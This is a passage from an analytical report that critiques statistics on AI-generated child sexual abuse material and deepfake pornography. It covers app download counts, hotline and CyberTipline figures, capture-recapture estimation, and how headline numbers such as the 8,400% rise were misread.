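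Sippy and colleagues mention news reports of fake nude images of more than 680,000 women made through a messaging app. If the 680,000 were really a count of images, and users had made four images of each woman, the number of women would be 170,000.

### App downloads

In January 2026, *Broken Promises*, by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, identified 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photographs or put them in bikinis or similar clothing. According to ISD, people had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times. A later Tech Transparency Project investigation, *Dangerous by Design*, gives 483 million.

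Both figures are lifetime totals, which cannot fall, so the lower one comes from a different set of apps. For the later investigation, researchers entered seven search terms in each store and tested the top ten results with AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist. They found that 18 of 46 apps in Apple's store and 20 of 49 in Google's could produce nude or scantily clad images.

Many of these apps are general photo editors or face-swap tools, and nobody knows how many of their users make sexual images. If 1% of the 483 million downloads led to five abusive images each, the total would be 24 million images. If 20% did, it would be 483 million images. The download totals also include people who deleted the app after a day, or who downloaded it before it could undress anyone. Two apps that produced topless images in the January tests would only put women in bikinis when the researchers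 retested them, but their lifetime downloads cover all versions.

Tests of what apps can do also don't measure how often people misuse them. Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores could be used* describes a working paper by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown, who tested 155 face-swap apps and found that 109 of them (70%) could create nude images of real people without their consent.

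### Models built to depict a particular person

People can adapt an image generator to reproduce one person's likeness, then share the adapted model as a file. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) collected public information about all models their creators had tagged "celebrity" on a popular model-sharing platform. They found 34,439, which users had downloaded 14.9 million times between November 2022 and December 2024.

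The number of people depicted is unknown. Several models can depict the same film star, and a few depict groups. Creators may also remake a model when a better image generator comes out. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when a new generator appeared, and some of the increase may have been remade models of people already depicted. The "celebrity" tag is also misleading, since one person given it had fewer than 10,000 followers on Instagram.

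A small number of people can strongly affect such counts. One user uploaded 975 of the models, and the 100 most popular models accounted for about 10% of downloads. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (2026), which covers 4,847 requests that offered rewards on a model-sharing platform, also found that a small group accounted for most of the deepfake-related activity.

The creators' tags give only a rough idea of how many models they intended for sexual images. They tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy", but only 0.2% "nude" and 0.1% "nsfw" (not safe for work). The platform forbids showing real people in a sexual context, so creators have a good reason to avoid explicit tags. Here is how the assumed share affects the number of images:

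| Share of downloads used for sexual images | Images per download | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2%, the share of models tagged "nude" | 10 | 300,000 |
| 14.5%, the share tagged "sexy" | 10 | 22 million |
| 50%, a guess | 100 | 745 million |

Hawkins and colleagues do not attempt such an estimate, because people make the images on their own computers. Their count also excludes privately shared models.

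The IWF has published a similar count for AI CSAM. In December 2025 it examined one dark web forum and found 202 models available there. Some reproduced the likenesses of identified abuse victims, child actors, influencers or young sports stars, while others were for particular sexual acts or body features. A count of models cannot be added to a count of images, because one model may produce no images and another thousands.

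The IWF does not break down the 202 models by type, so the number of children depicted is unknown. Removing all 202 from the forum would not show that fewer were in use, because people who have downloaded a model can keep using it offline and share copies. The count is still important because it shows that offenders on that forum could make new images of particular real children whenever they wanted, which a count of images already in circulation would not show.

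### Videos on a deepfake pornography site

Counting the videos on a site is a more direct measure, because each video is itself a piece of synthetic imagery. Han, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace*, studied the best-known site for such videos, which has since closed. In October and November 2023 they used a program to record the title, views and names of the people depicted from every public video page, without downloading any videos. They found 42,986 videos with more than 1.5 billion views in total.

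The videos named 3,803 different people. This is a minimum count of the site's victims, because up to 10% of the videos named nobody. The count also leaves out the performers whose bodies appear under someone else's face. Han and colleagues point out that these performers are harmed too.

The site claimed to allow only celebrities, but when the researchers looked up the 1,942 people who appeared most often, they found that 271 (14%) fell far below the site's own thresholds for fame. Actors and musicians still dominate the collection, so it cannot show how many pupils or office workers are victims. A simple average also cannot convert the number of videos into a number of victims, because the ten most targeted people each appeared in 400 to 900 videos, while more than 40% of those named appeared in only one.

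Views are even harder to interpret. A total of 1.5 billion views could come from 150 million people who watched ten videos each, or from 1.5 million who watched 1,000 each over the years.

### The claim that 96% or 98% of deepfakes are pornographic

Articles often repeat the claim that 96% or 98% of deepfakes are pornographic. The 96% comes from a 2019 report by Henry Ajder and colleagues at the company now called Sensity, and Sippy and colleagues correctly describe it as a share of deepfake videos found online. The 98% comes from a 2023 report by Home Security Heroes, a consumer website. That report counted 95,820 deepfake videos, 550% more than in 2019, which implies a 2019 total of about 14,700.

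Neither report used a random sample of synthetic media. The researchers looked for videos largely on websites and channels devoted to deepfakes, many of which existed to share pornography. The site that Han and colleagues studied had 42,986 videos in late 2023, equal to 45% of the Home Security Heroes total, so including or excluding a single site could greatly change the result.

The claim has also become broader as people repeat it. Han and colleagues, for example, give 98% as the share of all "online deepfakes", but the figure was calculated for videos and does not cover photographs, audio and most other AI-generated media.

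If 98% of the 95,820 videos were pornographic, only about 1,900 were not. Yet 8% of the British adults questioned by Sippy and colleagues said they had made some kind of deepfake, not necessarily a video, which would be about four million people nationally. Many of them probably never published the results, but 1,900 is still too few to be a believable total for the world's harmless face-swap videos.

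The pornographic share is even less informative today. CCDH estimates that Grok's account posted 4.6 million images in eleven days, about 1.6 million of them not sexualised. Adding those images to the 95,820 videos would reduce the pornographic share from 98% to 66%, even if every sexualised image counted as pornography, and one account would determine almost the whole result. No current study has a complete list of synthetic media from which to calculate a better percentage.

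### Site closures and migration

The site that Han and colleagues studied shut down in May 2025 after a service provider withdrew. A researcher who used the number of videos on the site as a proxy for prevalence would have recorded a drop from more than 40,000 to zero. The closure came a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which bans publishing intimate images without consent.

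*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined what happened on three other websites between November 2024 and September 2025. Each had at least one section where people shared or requested synthetic sexual imagery. For each of these sections, the researchers built a comparison from other pornographic sections of the same website that together had followed a similar path before the House vote, and measured how far the two diverged afterwards.

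Weekly posts rose 737 above the comparison in one website's deepfake section, 103 above it in another's section for AI-generated material, and 3,294 above it on a board for sexual requests. Posts did not change significantly in two other sections, one for fakes and one for celebrities.

The board with the largest increase in posts did not necessarily have the largest increase in images. The website with 737 extra posts displays totals that average 8.7 images, videos or links per post. If its deepfake section is typical of the site, that is about 6,400 extra items a week. The request board averaged about 12 posts per thread, so its 3,294 extra posts correspond to about 280 threads. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro read 1,000 opening posts and classed 86% as requests for synthetic imagery. At that rate, the extra threads would include about 240 such requests a week.

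The researchers conclude that activity moved to other sites instead of declining. The increases are convincing, but the cause is less certain. On one website, posts began to rise in March, weeks before the vote and the closure. Image generators were also improving, which could have made AI imagery grow faster than other pornography anyway. On the request board, the researchers had only nine sections to test against, so chance alone would produce the top result one time in ten. They also did not follow individual users from the closed site to the others.

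The study also found that the closed site, though the best known, was not the largest. It had 48,734 posts, while the relevant sections of two others had 104,418 and 359,400. The highest figure may include AI-generated pornography of people who do not exist, but researchers who followed only the best-known site would still have missed many posts.

In June 2026, Malwarebytes' *Deepfake posting sites depicting famous women taken down by feds* (2026) reported that US authorities had seized the domain names of two other deepfake sites. To find out whether such seizures reduce the total, researchers would need to track several other sites, starting before the seizures, and would still miss private groups. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that people on an anonymous imageboard were already posting links to longer-lasting and less visible spaces.

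## Estimating the part that no source sees

Hotlines, companies, surveys and web traffic all miss part of the total. But if two organisations keep lists of individual files, the overlap between their lists gives a clue to how much both have missed. Biologists count the fish in a lake the same way. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and check how many carry a mark. If very few do, the lake must hold many fish they haven't caught.

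### Two overlapping lists

This method is called capture-recapture, and its basic formula is the Lincoln-Petersen estimator, which Binette and Steorts (2021) explain in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*:

Total = number on first list × number on second list ÷ number on both

Suppose one hotline has listed 4,000 AI-generated files and another has listed 3,000, with 600 in common:

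4,000 × 3,000 ÷ 600 = 20,000

The first hotline has found 600 of the second hotline's 3,000 files, or 20%. If those 3,000 are typical, the first hotline has found 20% of all files. It has 4,000 files, so the total would be 20,000. Together the two hotlines have 6,400 different files, which would leave 13,600 that neither has seen.

The 95% interval runs from about 18,700 to 21,300, so chance has little effect. But if the hotlines exchanged lists of file fingerprints and this raised the overlap to 1,200, the estimate would halve to 10,000, even though nothing online had changed.

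### Why AI-generated files break the assumptions

The formula assumes a closed population, meaning that no files appear or disappear while the hotlines compile their lists. It also assumes that the lists are independent, that every file has the same chance of being listed, and that the hotlines match files correctly. AI-generated material can violate all four assumptions. Throughout the table, one hotline lists 4,000 files and the other lists 3,000.

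| Situation | True total | Overlap found | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 20,000 | 600 | 20,000 |
| Offenders replace half the files between the two counts | 20,000 at any time | 300 | 40,000 |
| Hotlines exchange lists | 20,000 | 1,200 | 10,000 |
| Exact hashes miss half the matches | 20,000 | 300 | 40,000 |
| Loose matching adds 600 false matches | 20,000 | 1,200 | 10,000 |
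| Another 480,000 files sit on private devices | 500,000 | 600 | 20,000 |

The population isn't closed, because people can generate new files without limit while hotlines get old ones removed. If half of the first hotline's files have been removed by the time the second starts looking, the overlap halves and the estimate doubles. Lists from the same week would reduce this problem, but they would be much shorter.

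The lists aren't independent because hotlines cooperate. Many members of INHOPE, the international association of hotlines, put the files they assess into a shared database called ICCAM. One purpose is to save analysts from assessing the same image every time it turns up, according to *Into the Light Index* (Stevenson, Krzeczkowska and colleagues, 2026), a report by the child safety institute Childlight. Cooperation can also reduce the overlap between lists. If one hotline gets a file removed within two days, the other may never find it.

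Near-duplicates make matching unreliable. Exact hashes miss resized copies, while a perceptual hash may match two different images generated from the same prompt. Comparing 4,000 files with 3,000 involves 12 million pairs, so an error in one of every 20,000 pairs would produce 600 false matches.

Files also differ in how easy they are to find. An image on a large public forum may end up on both lists, while one shared in a small group may end up on neither. If the same files are easy for both hotlines to find, the two-list formula underestimates the total. In an example by Binette and Steorts, two lists together contain 20% of all cases, and the formula gives only five-ninths of the true number. Neither hotline can find files on private devices, so the estimate leaves them out.

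Some of these problems raise the estimate and others lower it, so researchers couldn't safely treat the result even as a minimum.

### Three or more lists

Multiple systems estimation extends the method to three or more lists. With three lists, A, B and C, there are seven groups of files that researchers can count and an eighth, on no list, that they have to estimate. A simple version of the calculation is:

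Files on no list = (all three × only A × only B × only C) ÷ (only A and B × only A and C × only B and C)

Suppose 2,000 files are only on list A, 1,500 only on B and 1,000 only on C. Another 500 are on just A and B, 300 on just A and C, and 200 on just B and C, while 100 are on all three. The formula gives an estimate of 10,000 unseen files, for a total of 15,600. If only 50 files had been on all three lists, the estimate of unseen files would have been 5,000, so a few dozen matches can change the estimate by thousands.

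The third list lets researchers account for links between pairs of lists, such as when two hotlines exchange hashes. But the formula still assumes that the link between any two lists is equally strong among files on the third list and files not on it. Researchers can't test this assumption from the lists, because they would need to know how many files are on none of them.

### The dispute over modern slavery

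Researchers have used multiple systems estimation to count deaths in armed conflicts and people who inject drugs, according to the statistician Bernard Silverman. The most relevant application here is his own estimate of modern slavery in the UK, which the government published in 2014. In the five-list version of the data, the police, local authorities, charities, other government bodies and the public together identified 2,744 potential victims in 2013, only 221 of whom were on more than one list. The published estimate was 10,000 to 13,000 victims.

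Whitehead, Jackson and colleagues (2019), in *On the unreliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, reanalysed a version with a 95% interval of 9,889 to 13,063. It had left out four of the ten possible links between pairs of lists because a selection procedure based on statistical significance had not picked them. Including all ten barely changed the estimate but widened the interval to between 6,155 and 20,761. They also pointed to two estimates for the Netherlands in 2014, 17,812 and 7,840 victims, whose intervals did not overlap. They concluded that the method was unsuitable for estimating the number of slavery victims.

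Researchers who had worked on the British and Dutch estimates responded in *Misunderstandings of Multiple Systems Estimation* (Vincent, Bales and colleagues, 2020). Silverman accepted part of the problem, reporting in *Multiple-systems analysis for the quantification of modern slavery* that a small proportion of the possible models give rather different answers. In a presentation, Silverman (2020) called the conclusion tentative but argued that even rough estimates are very important for policy.

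Binette and Steorts tested the method on cases where they knew the answer. For example, local authorities had listed 94 potential victims, 40 of whom were also on other lists. The researchers used the overlaps among those 40 to estimate the full 94, then did the same with other lists from the UK, the Netherlands and Australia. The four techniques typically gave estimates 16% to 41% too low. Their 95% intervals contained the right answer in only 60% to 90% of the tests.

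Binette and Steorts found these results encouraging, but the tests could not include anyone who was on no list. Their theoretical work suggests that these missing people are a serious problem. Even fairly small differences in how likely people are to be listed can make an estimate half the true number, and using six lists instead of three hardly helps.

### Could the method count AI CSAM?

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of AI CSAM, though the IWF and NCMEC both have lists of AI-generated files that someone could compare. The IWF recorded 15,036 such files in 2024 and 2025, and NCMEC staff classed more than 158,000 as AI-generated from 2023 to 2025. The two-list formula would give a total of about 1.6 million files if 1,500 were on both lists, or about 475,000 if 5,000 were. Neither total would be reliable, because the lists cover different periods and hotlines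 exchange hashes.

Two lists of AI-generated files could also easily have no files in common, for example if one came from public websites and the other from an encrypted group. The Lincoln-Petersen formula would then require dividing by zero. *Multiple Systems Estimation for Sparse Capture Data* (2019) discusses the same lack of overlap in the British slavery data, where two of the 15 possible pairs of lists shared no cases.

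Seized devices would make a better second list, because they contain files that their owners never shared. If the police took a random sample of the distinct AI-generated abuse images on all the devices they seized in a year, and 1% were on a hotline's list of 15,000, that would suggest a total of about 1.5 million. But the people whose devices the police seize are not typical of all offenders, and some were caught because they shared files that a hotline or company already knew about.

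### Counting people instead of files

The method works better for counting people than for counting files. One computer can produce thousands of new files at a time, while new offenders and victims appear more slowly. A name and date of birth also usually identify a person more reliably than a hash identifies an image.

*CSA Scale Methodology 2023*, from the UK's National Crime Agency, applies the fish-counting approach to offenders of all kinds, not just users of AI. The recapture rate in proactive online investigations was about 10%, so the agency treats the offenders it knows about as a tenth of the total. It estimates that 680,000 to 830,000 UK-based adults pose varying degrees of sexual risk to children. That estimate is too low if the police watch known offenders more closely than other people, which raises the recapture rate, and too high if known offenders have learned to hide, which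 lowers it.

Estimates also depend on the method used. In the headline *Mark and recapture method doubles estimate of active sex offenders*, Police Oracle attributes the doubling of the agency's figure to the method, not to an increase in offenders.

A single list can be enough if it records how many times each person was caught. *Bayesian analysis of one-inflated models for elusive population size estimation* uses Italian court records to estimate how many people were involved in exploiting prostitution in 2014. Some people were charged more than once that year, and the number of repeat charges helps estimate how many people were never charged. Police could similarly record how often separate investigations lead to the same creator of AI CSAM. But if an arrest stops someone from offending, that person appears only once, which can make the hidden population look larger than it is.

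For policy, the number of victims would probably be more useful than the number of perpetrators. Researchers could estimate it by comparing the children in a country whom the police, schools and services such as Report Remove each learn about in a year. They would have to identify referrals, because if a school sends every case to the police, the resulting overlap can't be used to estimate the number of unseen victims. The estimate would exclude wholly synthetic images and children who never find out that an image exists, but it would be easier to interpret than an estimate of files, because each child counts once, however many images someone makes.

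### Why counts from different bodies do not add up

Adding up the figures from several organisations counts shared files more than once. In the example of the two hotlines, the lists add up to 7,000 files but contain only 6,400 different ones. Finding the number of different files requires knowing the overlap, as capture-recapture does.

INHOPE's totals include data from the IWF, which is a member, according to Stevenson and colleagues' technical note, *2026 Into the Light Index on Technology-Facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026). Adding the IWF's total to INHOPE's therefore counts the IWF's data twice. NCMEC is also a member of INHOPE but doesn't put its data into ICCAM, so adding NCMEC's figures to those from ICCAM avoids this particular problem.

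The same image can still reach both organisations by different routes. For example, a company might report an image to NCMEC, which passes the report to the British police. The police add the image to their national database, and the IWF grades it and adds its hash to a list. Other companies use that list to find copies, which they report to NCMEC. The image is now in the records of three organisations and can generate new reports for years. Stevenson and colleagues say that at least 45% of the material hotlines analyse is CSAM they already knew about.

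The sources also use different units. INHOPE counts images and the CyberTipline counts reports, so the sum of their figures has no clear meaning even if no image appears in both.

### Surveys in the Into the Light index

Childlight's index, published in May 2026, presents surveys of victims alongside data from hotlines and the CyberTipline, without combining them into a single total.

Stevenson and colleagues combined surveys of nationally or regionally representative samples using a random-effects model, which estimates an average rate while allowing the true rate to differ between studies. They estimated that 1.6% of children had been victims of CSAM or other image-based sexual abuse in the past year, with a 95% interval of 1.1% to 2.4%. The estimate for abuse at any time before the age of 18 was 5.2%.

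This category covers sexual images that someone took or shared without the child's consent. In principle it includes deepfakes and other AI-generated images, but the technical note says nationally representative surveys had not yet addressed abuse involving AI. The review covered studies published up to the end of 2024, so it could not include the deepfake figures that UNICEF published in 2026. The 1.6% is therefore an estimate of image-based abuse in general, and no part of it can be attributed to AI.

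The researchers also changed how they handled different recall periods. Twelve studies reported both past-year and childhood rates, and they used the average ratio between the two to estimate whichever rate was missing from other studies. If that ratio were four, for example, a survey that found a past-year rate of 2% would also contribute a childhood rate of 8%. This is a strong assumption, because in the index's own results the childhood rate is four times the past-year rate for online solicitation but only 1.2 times for exposure to unwanted sexual content.

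Readers who compare only the headline figures with those in the previous index could wrongly conclude that past-year abuse has fallen sharply and childhood abuse has risen. Stevenson and colleagues warn that these apparent changes reflect the new method of analysis rather than real changes in prevalence, and they also publish the unadjusted results.

### Reports per 10,000 people

For CSAM of all kinds, the index adds reports and removal notices from NCMEC, INHOPE and the IWF for each region, then divides by population:

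CSAM rate = reports and notices ÷ population × 10,000

| Region | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | 37.5 | 63.5 |
| North America | 36.6 | 41.6 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 102.8 | 55.4 |
| South Asia | 71.0 | 23.6 |

If the calculation includes both INHOPE's full total and the IWF's, it counts the IWF's notices twice. The index's summary also describes the rate as a number of images and videos, although the technical note calculates it from reports and notices.

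The changes between the two years are too large to be explained by changes in offending alone. South Asia's rate fell by two-thirds after NCMEC let companies bundle similar reports, and encryption may also have reduced reporting. Western Europe's rate rose by 69%, partly because hotlines sent more notices to the Netherlands. Dividing these notices by population is questionable, because they go to the country where the server is, and the offender and the child may both live elsewhere.

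One new hotline accounts for most of INHOPE's growth. Its total rose from 785,322 reports in 2023 to 2.5 million in 2024, of which 1.6 million came from SafeNet Bulgaria. SafeNet's analysts had searched a few forums where offenders split videos into single frames and shared each frame as a separate file. At 25 frames a second, a 30-second video can become 750 images. Without the Bulgarian reports, INHOPE's total would have been between 800,000 and 900,000, slightly more than in 2023.

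Because detection and encryption affect the figures so much, Stevenson and colleagues warn against using them as a proxy for the number of crimes.

### "Virtual" tags

The index's closest measure of AI CSAM is the share of files in ICCAM that analysts have tagged as "virtual". The tag covers images that are wholly or partly AI-generated, but also other computer-generated or digitally altered material. Analysts can choose "virtual", "not virtual" or "indeterminate". A file has no tag by default, so an AI image goes uncounted if an analyst overlooks the field.

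Virtual files rose from 1% of the total in 2023 to 2% in 2024. Among files hosted in North America, they rose from 2% to 5%, an increase of nearly 10,000 files. Stevenson and colleagues caution that analysts may simply have become better at recognising and recording such material.

Stevenson and colleagues describe the North American change as a rise of 150%, but the rounded percentages are consistent with a rise of anywhere from about 80% to 267%. They also say the change shows a similar trend to NCMEC's 1,325% rise in "AI-generated CSAM". But NCMEC's figure counts AI-related reports, and almost half of those it received in 2024 may have come from Amazon's scans of training data. The two increases therefore only weakly confirm each other.

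Most other regions had a lower share of virtual files in 2024 than in 2023, but they didn't necessarily host fewer. If analysts tag 5,000 files as virtual in both years while the total grows from 500,000 to 1.5 million, the share falls from 1% to 0.3%, which rounds to zero. Stevenson and colleagues suggest that a larger number of files in ICCAM may have lowered the share tagged as commercial material. It could have lowered the virtual share too.

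### Silverman's audit statement

Silverman, who produced the British slavery estimate, chairs Childlight's Technical Subcommittee and wrote the index's audit statement. He concludes that the work meets "a high professional standard" and describes a new blind peer review process with three rounds of feedback. The reviewers included subcommittee members as well as independent experts, so the audit was not entirely external.

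According to the same statement, the estimates depend on the exact definitions, the quality of the data and the methods of analysis. The statement is good evidence that Childlight carried out and documented its calculations carefully, but it doesn't show that analysts at dozens of hotlines tagged AI images correctly. Outsiders can repeat much of the survey analysis from published data, but not the analysis of the virtual tags, because INHOPE shared the ICCAM data with Childlight privately.

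## What the figures can and cannot support in policy arguments

Nobody has a reliable estimate of how much AI CSAM or synthetic intimate imagery exists, but many policy arguments do not need one. A legislator who wants to justify a ban on making AI-generated abuse images mainly has to show that people make them and that they do harm. A government deciding how many analysts to hire needs to know how many reports will arrive and how long each takes.

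| Claim | Evidence it needs | Does that evidence exist? |
|---|---|---|
| The material exists and can look real | A few verified examples | Yes. IWF analysts judged 2,562 images from one forum in one month realistic enough to pass as photographs |
| It is growing | Repeated measurements with the same method and search effort | Partly. Several counts rose, but methods, search effort or reporting may also have changed |
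| It is a certain share of all abuse imagery | A random sample of all abuse imagery | No. Shares exist only for particular organisations' records |
| It burdens investigators | Records of the time they spend on it | Only indirect evidence |
| A named product is a major source | A random sample of its output, and comparable figures for other products | The first half exists for Grok's public account |
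| A law reduced it | A measure that the law does not itself affect, and a comparison group | No |

Together, the counts are stronger evidence of growth than any one of them alone, because they have different weaknesses. A new checkbox on the CyberTipline form cannot increase the number of AI-generated videos that IWF analysts find, and neither the form nor the analysts' searches can make more children send suspected fakes to Report Remove. All three measures rose in their most recent comparisons. Publicity could have raised all of them, but it seems unlikely to account for all of the growth. The figures do not support a single overall rate of growth, because each percentage applies only to the thing counted. The IWF's own figures for 2025 range from a 34% fall in still images to a 26,385% rise in videos.

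### Investigators' workload

Ó Ciardha and colleagues argue that realistic AI images make it harder for the police to tell real abuse from synthetic, and so to find children in danger. Kale and colleagues add that investigators have more material to get through. Both points could be true even if AI images are rare. Suppose an investigator needs one minute for an ordinary file but 30 minutes to establish that an AI image shows no child at risk. If 1% of files are AI-generated, those files would take up about 23% of the investigator's time.

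The published figures don't show whether anything like this happens. Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite a survey in which 56% of law enforcement professionals had encountered AI nudify tools used on minors, but an officer who has seen one such case in a career counts the same as one who sees one a week. In IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026), an official at the National Crime Agency gives monthly totals of nearly 1,000 arrests and more than 1,200 children safeguarded, but these cover online sexual abuse of every kind. Timesheets from a sample of investigations would be more useful here than another count of images.

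### Blaming a particular product

Companies' reports are poor evidence about which products people misuse, because a company that searches harder sends more of them, and one that never looked for CSAM would appear safest. Engadget's *Reports indicate a massive uptick in AI-generated CSAM throughout the internet* (2025) said Amazon had reported 380,000 "instances of AI-generated CSAM", when the real number was zero. Pfefferkorn points out that such coverage made Amazon's AI products look uniquely prone to producing abuse imagery, which was unfair to the company and unhelpful to anyone trying to choose a safe tool.

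The random sample of Grok's posts is much better evidence, since it does not depend on how hard X searched, but it covers only one product. Conger and colleagues compared their estimate with the best-known deepfake pornography site, which had 43,000 videos at its peak, and reported that Grok's images surpassed other websites' collections. That compares nine days of still images, some of people in swimwear, with pornographic videos accumulated over years. The comparison is enough to call Grok's account a very large public source in early January 2026, but it cannot give Grok's share of the total, because most other tools deliver their images privately.

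### From 485,000 reports to a "flood" of images

The CyberTipline figure for the first half of 2025 shows how a number's meaning can change as people repeat it. NCMEC had received 485,000 reports with some connection to AI. The New York Times published the figure under the headline "A.I.-Generated Images of Child Sexual Abuse Are Flooding the Internet". Engadget then described the 485,000 as reports of AI-generated CSAM, "including still images and videos". A press release for a US Senate bill omitted the number but cited the Times for the statement that "AI-generated material has proliferated at an alarming rate in the past year", as Pfefferkorn recounts. The press release did not mention that the evidence was largely one company's use of a checkbox.

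The bill aimed to keep CSAM out of AI training data. Amazon's reports concerned CSAM in such data, so the sponsors would have had a more relevant figure if they had known what it meant. The figure would eventually have been much smaller, because Amazon kept only 4,376 of its 1.1 million reports for the year as real CSAM. But other companies sent NCMEC more than 12,000 reports about training data in 2025, and a few confirmed cases are enough to show that the problem exists.

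Techdirt argues that policymakers believed for six months in an unprecedented explosion, and proposed legislation and allocated resources on that basis. The press release is good evidence that the misunderstanding reached the Senate. Techdirt does not identify a budget or law that the right number would have changed, so the practical damage is harder to judge.

Mistakes can also make the problem look smaller. In the same article, Engadget wrote that only two of the 291,273 reports the IWF confirmed in 2024 were AI-generated. The two were videos from the first half of the year. The full year had 193 reports with realistic AI CSAM, almost 100 times as many.

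### Misquotations in research papers

Similar errors appear in academic papers. A paper that Kale and colleagues presented at a machine learning conference in July 2026 cites "more than 440,000 reports of AI-generated material" for the first half of 2025. At least 86% of those reports came from Amazon and involved no AI-generated images. Bloomberg had explained the Amazon reports six months before the conference.

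The paper compares the 440,000 with "7,000 reports in 2023-2024", but NCMEC's totals for those two years add up to 71,700. The 7,000 is probably the 6,835 reports from the first half of 2024, rounded and misdated. The resulting 63-fold rise is about right for the two half-years, but a reader would think it compared six months with two full years. The paper also cites a 400% rise in the IWF's AI reports, which also compares half-years. The rise for the whole of 2025 was 154%.

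The wrong figure does not affect the paper's main argument, which is that the legal limits on handling CSAM rule out many standard methods of AI safety research, however much of the material exists. But the figure appears in the introduction, which may well have more readers than the argument, and other papers can now cite a peer-reviewed source for it.

Ó Ciardha and colleagues misapplied an IWF percentage. They write that the IWF identified more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated images on one forum, "27% of which were classified as illegal under UK law". The 27% applies only to the 11,108 images that analysts assessed. Applied to all 20,254, it would mean about 5,470 criminal images, 84% more than the 2,978 that analysts found.

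### The 8,400% rise

In November 2026, newspapers in several languages reported that AI-related child abuse reports had risen by more than 8,400% in two years. The figure came from Childlight, whose index website shows it more exactly. The front page of Childlight's *2026 Into the Light Index on Global Child Sexual Exploitation and Abuse* (2026) gives an "8,411%" rise "in reports of AI-generated CSAM globally". The calculation uses two NCMEC totals:

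(400,000 − 4,700) ÷ 4,700 × 100 ≈ 8,411%

NCMEC gives the 2025 total only as "more than 400,000", which is too imprecise to support the last digits of the percentage. The description is also partly wrong, because the reports had a connection to AI, but only about 7,000 of them are in NCMEC's category for users who generated or possessed AI CSAM. "Globally" is easier to defend, since most CyberTipline reports concern users outside the United States, but the figure still covers only one country's reporting system.

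The result depends mostly on which 2025 figure goes into the formula:

| 2025 figure | Rise from 4,700 in 2023 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 million, NCMEC's original total | 31,815% |
| 400,000, the total without Amazon | 8,411% |
| 182,000, possessing, generating or attempting to generate AI CSAM | 3,772% |
| 7,000, generating or possessing it | 49% |

The last two rows are not fair measures of growth, because the 4,700 covers AI-related reports of every kind and NCMEC has not published a breakdown for 2023. The 2023 count is also a weak baseline, because companies had no box to tick for AI-related reports until that October. NCMEC has since removed Amazon from the 2025 total but left 2024 at 67,000, which may include almost 31,000 Amazon reports. Its page shows a sixfold rise in reports from 2024 to 2025, but the rise could be elevenfold with Amazon excluded from both years. The revised series may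 therefore understate recent growth in reports. The 8,411% figure still implies more than is known about growth in AI-generated images.

According to EconoTimes, Childlight itself warned that reporting practices can create the appearance of a surge. Some journalists passed the warning on. Tech Times UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Soar 8,400%* (2026) has an alarming headline, but its third paragraph explains that the figures do not represent 400,000 confirmed cases and that changes in detection may have contributed. IBTimes UK's *AI-Linked Child Sexual Abuse Reports Explode by More Than 8,400%* (2026) at least states below its headline that the reports went to a US hotline.

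Other outlets lost more of the meaning. The headline of عربي21 لايت's Arabic article *الذكاء الاصطناعي يفاقم استغلال الأطفال جنسيا* (2026) refers to 400,000 reports of fake images in a year, but the summary calls them "cases". 星島日報's Chinese-language newspaper article *全球AI兒童性虐待報告兩年激增8400%，深度偽造圖像成勒索工具* (2026) presents a worldwide rise in reports of material made with AI. The headline of Life.ru's Russian article *От обычного снимка до шантажа* (2026) says that deepfakes of naked children have increased by 8,400%, although the line below it correctly refers to complaints.

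A count can also give a very different impression when compared with the total. The 400,000 reports behind the 8,400% headlines were about 2% of all the reports the CyberTipline received in 2025.

### Low counts and hidden totals

Pfefferkorn sees the corrected data as good news, and argues in the letter to NCMEC that companies report very little AI CSAM and that Congress cannot make sound policy if it believes the volume is many times higher than it is. The argument concerns reported volume, and NCMEC's later total of 400,000 AI-related reports does not settle it, because most of those reports may not involve AI CSAM.

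Child protection organisations tend to see the same counts as a small part of the total. Engadget reported that when the New York Times story appeared, the IWF's interim chief executive, Derek Ray-Hill, called the AI material a "canary in the coal mine" and an "absolute tsunami". Most of it probably does go uncounted, since people can make images in private and victims may never find out. Similar gaps exist for online abuse in general. O'Neill (2026), in *Uncovering the true scale of online child sexual abuse in Scotland*, reports a Childlight estimate that 90,000 Scottish children, nearly 12%, experienced online solicitation in a year, far more than official records show.

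Low counts are therefore weak evidence of low prevalence. But the existence of a hidden part does not show that it is large. Icebergs make a misleading comparison because roughly nine-tenths of an iceberg is under water, so anyone who sees the tip can estimate the rest. Nobody knows the equivalent ratio for AI CSAM:

Total = number found ÷ share found

The IWF recorded 8,029 realistic AI files in 2025, but this count alone doesn't show how many existed. The total would be about 16,000 if the IWF recorded half of them, about 800,000 if it recorded 1%, and about 80 million if it recorded 0.01%.

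The Scottish comparison cannot supply the missing ratio, because surveys cover a wider range of experiences than police records do. The Childlight research also estimates that more than 150,000 Scottish children were victims of the non-consensual taking or sharing of sexual images, or of exposure to them, and many of those children would have no crime against themselves to report. Stevenson and colleagues add that children in regions with higher survey rates may be more aware of online risks and more willing to disclose them.

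The iceberg argument also becomes impossible to disprove if its proponents treat a rise in reports as evidence that abuse is growing and a fall as evidence that offenders have moved out of sight. They should state in advance what would change their minds, such as a random sample of seized devices in which AI-generated files were rare.

### Which policies need a number

Ó Ciardha and colleagues set out seven kinds of harm, including new images of children whose abuse ended years ago, blackmail with fabricated pictures, and teenagers who make sexual images of classmates, and largely avoid the dispute about volume. The IWF likewise argues that victims feel the creation and distribution of AI imagery as keenly as that of other abuse imagery. One child is enough to establish a harm of this kind, and IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse* provides hundreds of possible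 cases, although the children themselves judged whether the images were fake.

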